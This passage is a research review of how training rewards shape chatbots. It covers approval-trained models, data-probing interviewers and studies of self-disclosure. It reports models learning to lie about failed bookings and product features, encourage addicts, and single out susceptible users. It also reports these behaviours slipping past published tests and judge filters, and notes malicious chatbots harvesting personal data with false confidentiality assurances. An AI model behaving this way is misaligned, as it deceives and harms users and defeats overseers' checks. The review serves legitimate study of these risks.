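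When human judges compared single replies, they preferred the ones selected to get 20-word answers over the baseline by 12 percentage points, despite the possible rise in unfriendliness. They had no preference between the baseline and replies selected to get any answer. The joy signal has its own drawback, because a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects that a user wants to discuss.

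Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages a conversation would contain, which is closer to what a company measures. They couldn't train a model to predict this well. Similarly, engineers at Pinterest found it hard to attribute return visits to particular recommendations.

### One robot, three rewards

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) compared three rewards on a 28-centimetre robot as it gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall over 12 days. The robot could speak slowly, normally or fast, and answer concisely or in detail, which made six settings. In each condition, it was rewarded for one of three outcomes: a rating of at least 6 out of 7 from the visitor, a conversation that closed properly with thanks or a goodbye, or a conversation of at least two turns. Visitors gave the ratings, and three of the researchers watched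 by camera and voted on whether conversations met the other two criteria. The three conditions covered 480, 480 and 467 encounters.

The robot chose its settings by *Thompson sampling*. For each setting, the program keeps a range of plausible success rates, which narrows as results come in. Before each encounter, it draws a random value from each range and uses the setting with the highest value. It therefore uses successful settings more often, but still occasionally tries settings it has tested only a few times.

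The reward based on visitors' ratings favoured normal speed. The robot gave detailed answers at that speed in half of those encounters, though concise answers at the same speed had the best success rate, at 63%. The reward for a proper ending also favoured concise answers at normal speed. The reward for two turns favoured slow, concise speech and fast, detailed speech, each succeeding about 60% of the time. Although fast, detailed speech was among the best settings for keeping people talking, it never led to a proper ending in the condition that rewarded one.

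However, that contrast rests on eight encounters. Encounters with detailed answers at normal speed ended properly 36% of the time, so detail alone can't explain the failures. Four of the six settings had success rates between 33% and 39% under this reward, so it is hard to tell which was best. The conditions also ran on different floors and at different times, so the visitors may have differed. Song and colleagues tried a version that chose settings at random, but it ran mainly on holidays and they judged the comparison unfair. Still, the results suggest that the choice of reward matters even when a system can change very little.

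### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that could say anything, so it could learn to flatter users, unlike a robot that can only change its speed and level of detail. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10.

In each round, the chatbot held a new batch of conversations. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad examples, then made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. The researchers repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000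 situations, which the researchers divided into 28 sub-environments across four settings.

Twelve of these were in a therapy setting, in which users described a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft and gave high ratings for encouragement. One simulated user was a pharmacist who spent too much on lottery tickets and was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her she was only borrowing against her winnings. Four more covered politics, where the original model already tended to agree with users. After training, it endorsed even extreme views.

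In the four booking sub-environments, a user asked for a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets, but the booking software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as though nothing were wrong, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the other eight sub-environments, users were unsure about doing something risky for the first time, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. The trained chatbot left out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. The researchers had arranged for those users to enjoy the experience, which could raise their ratings of the chatbot's later messages.

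The original model had behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. The training relied only on random variation in the chatbot's replies, not on a search for harmful tactics, and many of the best-rated replies went directly against the model's safety training. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters compared with Llama's 8 billion, changed in the same way.

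### Targeting the 2%

Few people who ask a therapy chatbot for help with an addiction want it to encourage the addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations in which most users rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else.

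This version made the two groups easy to tell apart by giving the chatbot a note about each user before the conversation. The notes on susceptible users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When so few users are susceptible, targeting them is worthwhile only if the cue is very strong, and an explicit note is close to the strongest possible cue.

Further experiments weakened the cue but made half the users susceptible. When the researchers removed the note and left clear hints in the user's message, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster. When the hints were subtle, it struggled to distinguish susceptible users from others after one message but managed after two. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to find out who was susceptible during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible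 users and 20% of those with others.

In one version, the notes said which colour each user liked instead of mentioning gullibility. Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot picked up this difference faster than it had picked up gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. A chatbot can therefore target people without understanding what makes them vulnerable, as long as some detail about them predicts a better score. It is uncertain whether subtle cues would be enough when only 2% of users are susceptible, because the experiments with subtle cues didn't use such a small group.

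### Tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the chatbot answers quiz questions that come with the user's own guess. In the other, it comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution that the user claims to like, dislike or have written. In the toxicity test, it completes unfinished sentences. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained only with susceptible users. The therapy chatbot scored the same as the original after training with a group of users in which 2% were susceptible.

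The behaviour the chatbots learned carried over to some new situations. A chatbot trained to give advice on risky actions consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to a booking task. The tests did not include anyone who wanted approval for a bad plan.

A language model that read conversations from the training settings did better. It recognised open encouragement of harm and extreme political agreement, but often missed subtle nudging. Outside auditors usually can't run this check because only the developer has the training conversations.

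The researchers also asked the therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good, including when it told a man three days off methamphetamine to take a little to get through the week. In that case it also wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back to therapy, although the training had never rewarded return visits. The instructions had repeatedly pressed the chatbot for deeper motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so what looks like a plan to retain him may not be one. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

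### Safety data and filters

One attempted remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using published collections of good and bad replies. This did little in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the published tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

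The other remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations chosen for training. The researchers discarded those it found harmful or, in some runs, used them as bad examples. They tried several sets of instructions for the judge, and none was clearly best. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour but left a good deal of it. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that got through.

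Filtering backfired in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began discouraging people from booking. It told one user who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. The judge could see the booking errors and had been instructed to treat hiding them as deception, yet it let many of these replies through. Users discover a false confirmation when they turn up without a ticket, but may never learn that a booking failed if they have been persuaded to stay at home.

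In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll (2024) compares this to whack-a-mole because removing one form of manipulation allows a subtler one to emerge as long as users' feedback rewards it. Carroll also says that every remedy the researchers tried failed, but in the published results the filters did reduce harm in some settings.

### Asking for the rating later

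Instead of adding a filter, developers can change the reward itself by changing when users give their ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings that simulated customers gave either straight after the conversation or after learning how their purchase had turned out.

Each customer wanted a product with a particular feature and could buy one of three options or nothing. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Liang and colleagues scored the result as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product without the required feature. If she bought a suitable product, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, if the cheapest suitable television costs $400 and she pays $500 for another suitable one, she scores 0.8.

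Training a chatbot on customers' immediate ratings steadily raised their satisfaction, but their actual results fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had it when none did. A chatbot trained on later ratings told the customer that none was suitable, and this training improved both satisfaction and results.

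The reason is easiest to see by writing the two ratings as averages:

immediate rating ≈ E_(s∼b)[U(s)], later rating ≈ E_(s∼w)[U(s)].

Here s is the true state of affairs, such as which features a television has, and U(s) is how well things will go for the customer if s is true. The belief b is what she thinks after talking to the chatbot, while w comes from a separate model that simulates the outcome without reading the conversation. Suppose the chatbot makes her 90% sure that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, when it doesn't. She expects a result of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and rates the conversation accordingly, but the true result is −1. A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing b, but its claims have no direct effect on w. The simulation may still be wrong, but the chatbot has no incentive to distort it.

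Liang and colleagues found similar patterns with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses, and training on later ratings also gave better results in an online study with human participants. After training on shopping alone, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse than the original model on general tests of truthfulness and related problems, while the one trained on later ratings did better. Published tests can therefore sometimes detect this kind of damage, though the ones Williams and colleagues chose did not.

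Later ratings work well here because a customer soon discovers that her television lacks a feature. They should also discourage false booking confirmations, but they would help less when a chatbot talks a user out of a trip, because she may never learn what happened. For a companion app, the outcome that matters might be whether someone is lonelier a year from now, which no one can simulate with much confidence. Later ratings also still measure approval, so they wouldn't prevent cases like that of Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories.

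### Were the simulated users rigged?

Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users would reward, so a critic could say that the chatbot merely learned what they had set it up to learn. They partly agree, calling the setting about risky actions unrealistic because users who took the harmful action went on to have a good experience, and accepting that real booking software doesn't fail every time. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, and make no claim about how common it would be. They also argue that some real users do prefer validation to good advice, and that a small minority of such users is enough for the behaviour to emerge.

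Simulated users can't show how often real ones would reward encouragement to gamble, but this objection has much less force against the findings about training. The researchers didn't build in how quickly a safety-trained model would give way, that it would sort users by favourite colour, or that a filter would lead it to discourage users instead of lying about bookings. The booking setting also assumes little about users' weaknesses, since any sensible person who can't see that the booking failed would be pleased to hear that it succeeded.

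The argument from small minorities is weaker than it first appears, because the 2% were users of a therapy chatbot whose conversations were all about harmful temptations, and they reliably gave high ratings for encouragement. Such conversations would be a small part of a general-purpose product's traffic, and real users vote much less often and less consistently. Jaques and colleagues found in both of their experiments that people voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. However, a large company collects far more votes and could train on them for longer.

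Evidence from real people would be more conclusive. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, released at about the same time, which found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers are right. This supports the general mechanism, but the stakes were lower and the people were evaluators rather than users seeking help. Williams and colleagues didn't train on real users because it would have been expensive and, in settings such as addiction, ethically doubtful.

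The researchers also tried rewarding conversations of up to ten exchanges, where slower tactics might work. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond the level seen with one or two exchanges. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

This experiment rewarded approval rather than time spent. The main conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and the score did not count return visits or hours of use. The experiment is therefore direct evidence about training on thumbs up, but only indirect evidence about training for engagement. Rewards for approval and engagement can favour different behaviour. A user who hears that her table is booked may give a thumbs up and leave at once. When Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot replies to get any answer at all, the replies were more often controversial,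 and human judges liked them no better than the baseline.

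## Chatbots trained to draw out information

A chatbot trained on approval may learn to flatter people, but flattery won't necessarily get them to reveal more. Since 2025, several groups have trained chatbots with rewards for what users reveal, or for something close to it, nearly always using simulated users. They wanted better interviewers and more attentive assistants, and were not looking for manipulation.

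### A customer-service bot that collects market data

*Towards Proactive Information Probing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProChatIP, a customer-service bot that answers people's questions and sometimes asks one of its own to get information the company wants. In the paper's invented example, a user of a commodity exchange asks for the price of iron ore, then asks why it is still rising when the inventory situation looks bad. An ordinary bot replies that prices have been volatile, and the conversation ends. The probing bot gives the same reply, adds "Sounds like you follow the market", and asks whether the user has been tracking inventory levels. The user answers that there is a serious backlog, market sentiment is poor and consumption is slow.

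The remark about following the market is a small compliment that makes the next question seem natural. It is relevant and fair, since the user has just mentioned inventories. But the bot doesn't mention that the exchange could use the answer to refine its own pricing models, which is the use Huang and colleagues have in mind. Neither bot explains why the price is rising, which is what the user wanted to know.

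In the working system, a large language model writes the replies, and a much smaller model decides before each one whether to ask for the information or just answer the user. Training changes only the small model. It first learned from 600 synthetic conversations based on eight rules, such as asking after the user's own question has been answered. It then practised on simulated users whose instructions gave them reasons to refuse, such as a question that interrupted them or seemed unrelated. A conversation ended when the bot got its information or after eight turns.

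| What the bot does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks and gets the information | +2.0 |
| Asks and meets a refusal | −1.0 |
| Asks and the user ignores the question | −0.2 |
| Holds back just after a refusal | +1.5 |
| Holds back just after an ignored question | +0.3 |
| Holds back for a second turn in a row | −2.0 |

Everything else earns zero, and each turn's reward counts for 1% less than the one before. This discount barely matters in such short conversations, since a bot that succeeds on its first turn earns 2.0 and one that waits a turn first earns 1.98. The penalty for staying passive matters far more. If the bot spends two turns on pleasantries before succeeding, the penalty of −1.98 cancels the 1.96 it earns for success, leaving a total of −0.02.

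The penalty for refusals is weaker than it looks, because a bot that annoys someone loses no reward overall if it then backs off. A bot that is refused and then holds back earns −1.0 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about +0.5. If it then asks again and succeeds, its total is about 2.4, more than it would have earned by succeeding at once.

Huang and colleagues tested ProChatIP on 2,400 pairs of financial questions, in which the user wanted the answer to one question and the bot had to obtain the answer to the other. With GPT-4o mini writing the replies, ProChatIP got the information in 87% of conversations, barely more than the 86% for the same language model with written instructions to plan its own probing. But ProChatIP took 1.9 turns on average instead of 3.1, and users refused or ignored 25% of its questions instead of 50%. A second baseline, which drafted suggestions for itself before every reply,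 succeeded in only 64% of conversations and took 4.1 turns, and users refused or ignored 65% of its questions. When a smaller model wrote the replies, the gap in success rates was wider, with ProChatIP at 74% and the better baseline at 61%.

Reinforcement learning made the bot pushier. On one of the two question sets, the version that had learned only from the synthetic conversations succeeded 65% of the time, took 3.5 turns and had 21% of its questions refused or ignored. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded 81% of the time in 2.4 turns, but the share of failed questions rose to 35%. A version that skipped the synthetic conversations and learned from the reward alone reached 64%. So a reward that includes a penalty for refusals can still produce more of them if success pays well and silence costs more. (With the smaller language model, reinforcement learning left refusals about the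 same.)

The reported satisfaction scores need care, because nobody asked the users how satisfied they were. The formula is

satisfaction = (C + 5(1 − r)) / 2,

where C is a rating from 1 to 5 of how smoothly the bot's questions fit into the conversation, and r is the share of them that the user refused or ignored. Whether the user got any help doesn't enter into it. When Huang and colleagues used the more powerful GPT-5.2 to write the replies, ProChatIP left 24% of users' own questions unanswered, against 8% and under 1% for the two baselines. It still had the highest satisfaction score, at 4.4.

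Only six people took part in the human trial. They played customers with set questions, had five conversations with each bot, and could decline to answer at any time. ProChatIP also performed best in this trial, but six people playing a role cannot show how a customer with an urgent problem would react.

### Paying most for the last secret

The questioning system in *RPS* pays no penalty for refusals at all. Playing a lawyer, it asks a reluctant client one question in each of ten rounds. The reward for round t is

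r_t = (d_(t−1) − d_t) / d_(t−1),

where d_t is the distance between what the lawyer has learned by then and the full facts. In other words, it is the share of the remaining gap that the round has closed. If the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8, the reward is 0.2, but if it shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is 0.5. The designers scaled it this way so that learning would not stall late in the conversation. A side effect is that the last facts pay the most, and these are probably the ones that the client least wants to give up.

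The designers wrote the system's questioning styles by hand, including open-ended questions, precise questions, questions that cross-check details, and confrontational questions meant to compel disclosure. One sample confrontational question cites surveillance footage that contradicts the client's story. The simulated lawyer has no footage, so a question modelled on this sample would be a bluff. After ten rounds, switching between styles had recovered the facts better than any single style.

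The styles did not include small talk, which probably wouldn't have worked on this simulated client. Under its instructions, the client must admit damaging facts when a question targets them directly but may otherwise leave them out, however friendly the questioner is. Real clients may well respond differently to friendliness, but a system that learns from a simulation can learn only the tactics that work in it.

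### Learning rapport from human interviewers

*RaPSIL* (Hama, Otsuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot interviewer that uses small talk and is designed to ask about worries, personality and life goals without making people uncomfortable. Three human interviewers first held typed conversations in Japanese with 52 people. The interviewers were told to chat naturally, as people do when they first meet, and to work their questions into the conversation. They also noted the intention behind each remark they made, such as showing empathy or changing the subject.

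GPT-4o scored these conversations out of 30, with up to ten points each for naturalness, suitability for the other person, and strategy, which included drawing out missing information. Hama and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate those that scored at least 24, roughly the top fifth. The model then interviewed simulated respondents, and its best conversations became new training data. For the weaker ones, GPT-4o identified what had gone wrong and wrote improved remarks, which the interviewer could consult as examples in similar situations. The researchers repeated the whole process five times. They rewarded the interviewer for how it conducted the conversation, as judged by GPT-4o, rather than simply for how much people disclosed.

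Thirty people then talked to this interviewer and three others, for 25 turns each. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.9 for fun and 3.5 for wanting to talk again, significantly higher than the other three. An interviewer trained to imitate all the human conversations, good and bad, averaged 1.9 for wanting to talk again.

The evidence that RaPSIL learned more about people is much weaker. Participants had described themselves in writing beforehand, and RaPSIL's conversations brought out 29% of those facts on average, compared with 27% for an untrained model that had only written instructions. The standard deviations were between 13 and 17 points. When software sorted what people had told each interviewer by topic, RaPSIL had drawn out about 8.8 statements per person about dislikes, personality and goals, which Hama and colleagues regard as the sensitive topics, compared with 11.0 for the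 untrained model. Another version, which had learned to prefer GPT-4o's improved remarks to the original model's, drew out 13.6, though it sometimes asked questions in rapid succession, which felt like pressure. These counts don't measure how deep the disclosures were, but they give little support to the idea that people reveal more in a more pleasant interview. Experiments that vary only the interviewer's warmth would test this better.

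Off-topic statements, such as one about a cactus that had suddenly grown in direct sunlight, were most common with RaPSIL, at 3.1 per person compared with 1.8 or fewer for the other three interviewers. Hama and colleagues interpret RaPSIL's digressions as a deliberate strategy for building rapport. A simpler explanation is that the examples contained small talk, because the human interviewers were instructed to chat, and the score favoured it, because GPT-4o gave points for natural, colloquial conversation.

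Selection and practice may still have strengthened the habit. Off-topic statements made up about 12% of what people told RaPSIL, compared with 7% of what they told the interviewer that imitated every human conversation. Hama and colleagues did not test the parts of their method separately, so the cause of this difference is uncertain. Every conversation had the same length, so a digression took up turns that could have gone to other questions but did not make the conversation longer for the respondent.

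### Rewards for curiosity

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, rewarded a model for working out what kind of person it was talking to. In one simulated setting it taught students with different learning styles, and in the other it recommended exercise to people whose age, personality and injuries it had to discover. Unlike ProChatIP, it was meant to use what it learned for the user's benefit.

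After each reply from the user, the system updates its belief b, which assigns a probability to each type of user. On top of the usual reward at the end of the conversation, the model earns

γφ(b_(t+1)) − φ(b_t)

at each turn, where φ measures how good the belief is and γ is the discount. If φ is the probability given to the user's true type, the model earns a reward for improving its picture of the user.

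Because the reward is for improvement, the model gains nothing from prolonging a conversation once it has stopped learning. Suppose the probability of the true type starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 and then 0.9, and stays there. If the reward after each turn were the probability itself, a two-turn conversation would earn 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 and a five-turn conversation would earn 4.3, although the model learned nothing in the last three turns. A reward for improvement gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 in both cases, ignoring the discount. With γ just below one, the extra turns slightly reduce the total. Wan and colleagues found that, as this arithmetic predicts, the reward for plain accuracy prolonged conversations and the reward for improvement did not.

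They also draw on a theorem that adding an improvement term of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. The term helps the model find that policy sooner, because the model no longer has to wait until the end of the conversation for a reward. Strictly, the theorem holds only when conversations can go on indefinitely, so that discounting shrinks the final term to nothing. In a conversation that stops after a few turns, the model still gains something by finishing with an accurate picture.

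Another version of the reward was based on *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model's belief about the user is. It rewarded the model for becoming surer, whether or not it was right. This had a more troubling result, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". A model can become surer by learning about someone, or by steering that person into acting like a type it already expects. Rewarding accuracy avoids this problem, but only if the developers know each user's true type, as they do when they have written the simulated users themselves. A company training on real conversations usually wouldn't know, and might reward certainty instead because it is easier to compute.

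### What each objective favours

| Objective | Charge for time | Charge for discomfort | Does the user hear why? | Conversation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, ProChatIP | Small discount, large penalty for two passive turns | Penalty for refusals, outweighed by the bonus for backing off | The bot must give a reason, but not the real one | A quick answer followed by a question |
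| *RPS* | None within ten rounds | None | Not required | Ten rounds of pointed questions |
| Hama and colleagues, RaPSIL | None within a fixed length | Indirect, through GPT-4o's score | Not required | A friendly chat with questions worked in |
| Wan and colleagues, improvement | Small discount | None in the curiosity term | Not required | A few revealing questions |
| Wan and colleagues, plain accuracy | None, and extra turns pay more | None in the curiosity term | Not required | Early discovery, then a long conversation |

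ProChatIP's instructions come closest to requiring honesty about the purpose of a question. Before asking, the bot must write a sentence that gives a reason for the question and connects it to what came before. In one sample conversation, the user asks about a firm's strategy, and the bot then asks for the firm's total commercial mortgages, saying the figure would shed light on that strategy. Its actual reason for asking was that its task was to collect the figure. An explanation like this makes the question more persuasive without telling the user who benefits from the answer. RaPSIL generates a note stating the intention behind each remark, which the interviewer does not say to respondents. A developer could show them these notes to give them something closer to the real reason.

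Some developers of assistants for other tasks directly penalise questions that take users effort to answer. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes a reward that subtracts 0.1 for each question that takes moderate effort to answer and 0.5 for each one that takes a lot, and adds 0.05 if all the questions are easy. This would do little to discourage "How was your weekend?", which is easy to answer. Penalising every exchange would discourage it, but according to *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026), that can also make an assistant worse at its task, because it stops asking for information it needs.

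Rewarding a system for information therefore does not always produce small talk. ProChatIP's conversations became shorter after reinforcement learning, even though more of its questions were refused. This is partly because a conversation ended as soon as the bot succeeded. The bot also had little opportunity to chat, since its instructions forbade it to ask questions on turns without a probe. Wan and colleagues' improvement reward is better evidence because their model wrote its own replies and could have padded the conversation, as it did when they rewarded plain accuracy.

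There appears to be no published experiment in which irrelevant small talk emerged from a data-quality reward without anyone designing it in. RaPSIL learned from people who were told to chat, while ProChatIP and the system in *RPS* could choose only from options that didn't include small talk. The longer conversations under the plain accuracy reward are a form of padding, but they aren't necessarily irrelevant. Pang and colleagues came closer when they found off-topic questions, but they were choosing among replies that BlenderBot had already written, and they measured the length of the answers, not their value as data.

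These results don't rule out that an AI interviewer could learn to ask about people's weekends to get more information from them. To test this, researchers would have to let the interviewer say anything, reward it for the facts it collects over a whole conversation, and give it respondents who might open up after a chat. None of these experiments did all three.

### How AI interviewers are scored

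Earlier studies, according to *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), judged chatbots partly by how long people talked and how much they disclosed, but newer tests pay more attention to whether an answer is useful. *InterviewPlayground* measures the useful material in an interview as

relevant response volume = Σ RQ(x) · len(x),

where len(x) is the length of answer x and RQ(x) rates its relevance to the research question as 0, 1 or 2. Fifty words about a weekend score nothing, while fifty words that directly address the question score 100. Small talk could still raise the total indirectly if it made later answers longer.

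Two further measures are how much of the interview guide the answers cover and how many relevant answers fall outside it. *SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer built to notice unexpected themes, also gives credit for insights not covered by the guide. A digression can therefore earn points, but only if it leads back to the research question.

The interviewer gets separate scores for coherence and for how well its questions respond to the answers. A language model also counts leading questions, unclear questions and remarks meant to build rapport. More rapport is not treated as better, since the right amount depends on the style of interview. Participants rate their comfort and overall experience. None of the measures penalises length, so an interviewer that used the full 30 minutes would score lower only if participants enjoyed the interview less.

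To check the simulation, the researchers had five AI interviewers question 450 people about weight management, Asian American politics or using AI at work. The interviewer that collected the most relevant material asked specific questions about every subtopic, followed up on thin answers and made clear when it was changing the subject. Repetition was the most common cause of a bad experience, and one participant complained of being asked the same question for the sixth time.

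An interviewer's results with simulated participants predicted its results with people well, with correlations averaging 0.86 across 12 measures. The correlation was lower for overall experience (0.67) and comfort (0.60). Simulated participants tended to say outright when they didn't want to discuss something, which prompted the interviewer to move on. Real people often mentioned their discomfort only in the survey afterwards, so the interviewer kept probing. Penalising an interviewer for participants' refusals would miss much of this discomfort, and an interviewer trained on simulated people would learn to rely on objections that real people often don't voice.

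## Experiments with people: small talk, reciprocity and disclosure

Training can't teach an AI interviewer to ask about people's weekends unless the question gets real people to say more. Simulated respondents can't show whether it does, but researchers tested such tactics on real people long before language models, using computers that followed a script.

### Computers that confide first

People who hear something personal often share something personal in return, which psychologists call *reciprocity*. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether consumers do this with computers. How likely they were to reveal intimate information depended on whether the computer first revealed something about itself and on the order of its questions. In a second experiment, an intimate exchange also affected people's later behaviour as consumers. A company could therefore profit from such an exchange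 even if it never used the information people revealed.

Bickmore and Cassell's *Relational Agents* (2001) described an animated estate agent at the MIT Media Lab that made small talk. Buyers need to trust the person selling them a home, and people often build trust by chatting first, so a program might be able to do the same. The small talk increased trust, but the paper reports this effect only for extroverted users. A system rewarded for trust would then do best to chat with outgoing people and get to the point with everyone else. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to treat users differently in this way, and a system could probably tell from a few messages how outgoing someone is.

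Lee and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to a chatbot that talked with people over several weeks. Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) report in *Dialoging Resonance* that people revealed deeper thoughts and more feelings on sensitive topics when this chatbot disclosed a lot about itself than when it disclosed little.

Liang, Shi and colleagues then tested which kinds of self-disclosure matter. They had 372 people chat with a bot about films and about the pandemic. One version mentioned only facts about itself, another added opinions, a third added feelings, and a fourth matched the user's kind of disclosure. After a factual remark about films, people replied with 6.7 words on average, compared with 8.5 after an opinion and 8.9 after a feeling. On the pandemic, the averages were 9.7, 11.5 and 12.4. Replies also became more personal, though usually less personal than the bot's own remarks. Most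 of the gain in length came with opinions, and feelings didn't lengthen replies significantly more.

These comparisons pool individual turns, and the bot didn't confide at every turn, so some of the difference may come from the questions that accompanied its remarks. All the versions made small talk, so the experiment shows the effect of confiding, not of small talk itself.

People can also like a system less when it confides in them. In an experiment by Park, Lee and Yoon, an on-screen agent that revealed more intimate details drew deeper disclosures from people, but they liked and trusted it less. They expected to become closer in the long run to an agent that kept to general matters at a first meeting. Training would favour the agent that confides too much if it rewarded what people disclose in a single interview, but the more reserved one if it rewarded retention.

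### When a serious interviewer does better

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Confiding in and Listening to Virtual Agents*, interviewed 316 applicants for a real job by text chat. About half talked to Kaya, a cheerful female character who made small talk, used emoticons and mentioned her own role model. The others talked to Albert, a reserved male character who rarely chatted and gave replies such as "Understood." Applicants found Kaya more like a friend but were more willing to confide in Albert, although the researchers had expected warmth to help.

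Confiding here meant letting the hiring manager see something risky, such as a personal weakness or an opinion the applicant wasn't sure of. Li, Zhou and colleagues also say that applicants were more honest with Albert, but the evidence is weak. Average scores on a questionnaire that detects self-flattery were 12.7 with Albert and 12.9 with Kaya, and the choice of interviewer had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for trust. The characters also differed in sex, appearance and manner of speaking, so small talk may have had little to do with the result.

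*Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (Cox, 2024) found a similar pattern when 156 people discussed flossing with a chatbot. Those who didn't floss every day, and so had something to admit, gave more specific and useful answers to a formal chatbot than to a casual one.

People might expect a serious manner in both settings. An AI interviewer trained there on a data-quality reward might learn to be brisk and might never produce the small talk in the running example. Moon's reciprocity has more experimental support than small talk, which researchers have seldom tested separately from the other things that make an interviewer friendly.

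### Four ways to ask for personal data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested what happens when somebody deliberately sets up a chatbot to collect personal data. They wrote instructions for four strategies and ran each on three openly available models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B). They randomly assigned 502 people to the 12 chatbots. The participants knew only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot, and they could choose any topic.

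Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from hobbies to credit card numbers. Its counts agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 60 conversations. Participants then answered questions about trust, privacy and whether they had given false information. At the end, the researchers explained the study's real purpose and let participants withdraw their data.

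| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Personal details collected | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally | Close to none | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | Most, level with benefit-first | 16 |
| Benefit-first | Helped with the request, then asked | Most, level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Helped, sympathised, told stories about other people, then asked | Fewer than direct, more than benign | 4 |

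The researchers had expected the benefit-first chatbot to collect the most personal details, but it collected no more than the direct one. One likely reason is that the direct chatbot helped people before asking in 54% of its conversations, without being told to. The reciprocal chatbot collected less than these two, although it asked for personal details about as often. Its questions may have stayed closer to what people were talking about and so covered fewer of the standard details, such as age and city.

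People showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the benefit-first one. One participant felt interrogated. Another wanted advice on changing jobs and had to repeat the question after the chatbot asked for a name and age. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few people found its stories inauthentic. People trusted it about as much as they trusted the benign one, and judged its questions just as relevant and justified.

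They also said they had given it less false information than they gave the direct and benefit-first chatbots. To check these reports, Zhan and colleagues compared a sample of conversations with the details participants had already given to Prolific, the site that recruited them. In the 61 cases they could check, 57 people had been honest about whether they had lied. The last column of the table shows which chatbots the 40 confirmed liars had talked to. These counts fit what participants said about themselves, but they aren't rates of lying, since people who reveal less also have fewer chances to lie.

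The larger Llama model collected more personal information than either smaller model. People noticed that it asked for too much, often through several questions in a row, but they didn't see it as riskier or trust it less. Mistral usually asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges and then gradually returned to answering questions.

The reciprocal strategy combined sympathy, stories, validation and assurances of confidentiality, so the trial can't show which of these worked. An assurance of confidentiality from a chatbot built to harvest data is a lie, and it might have worked without any rapport.

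### Rewarding quantity or truth

The best strategy depends on what the developers count. Suppose, with invented figures, that a direct chatbot collects 10 details per person, of which 6 are true, and a reciprocal one collects 7, of which 6.6 are true. The direct chatbot scores higher, 10 to 7, if every detail earns a point, but the reciprocal one scores higher, 6.6 to 6, if only true details do. If each false detail also loses a point, the reciprocal chatbot leads by 6.2 to 2. Zhan and colleagues could check only basic facts such as age and employment, and only in a sample, so the trial doesn't establish which of the real chatbots collected more true details in total.

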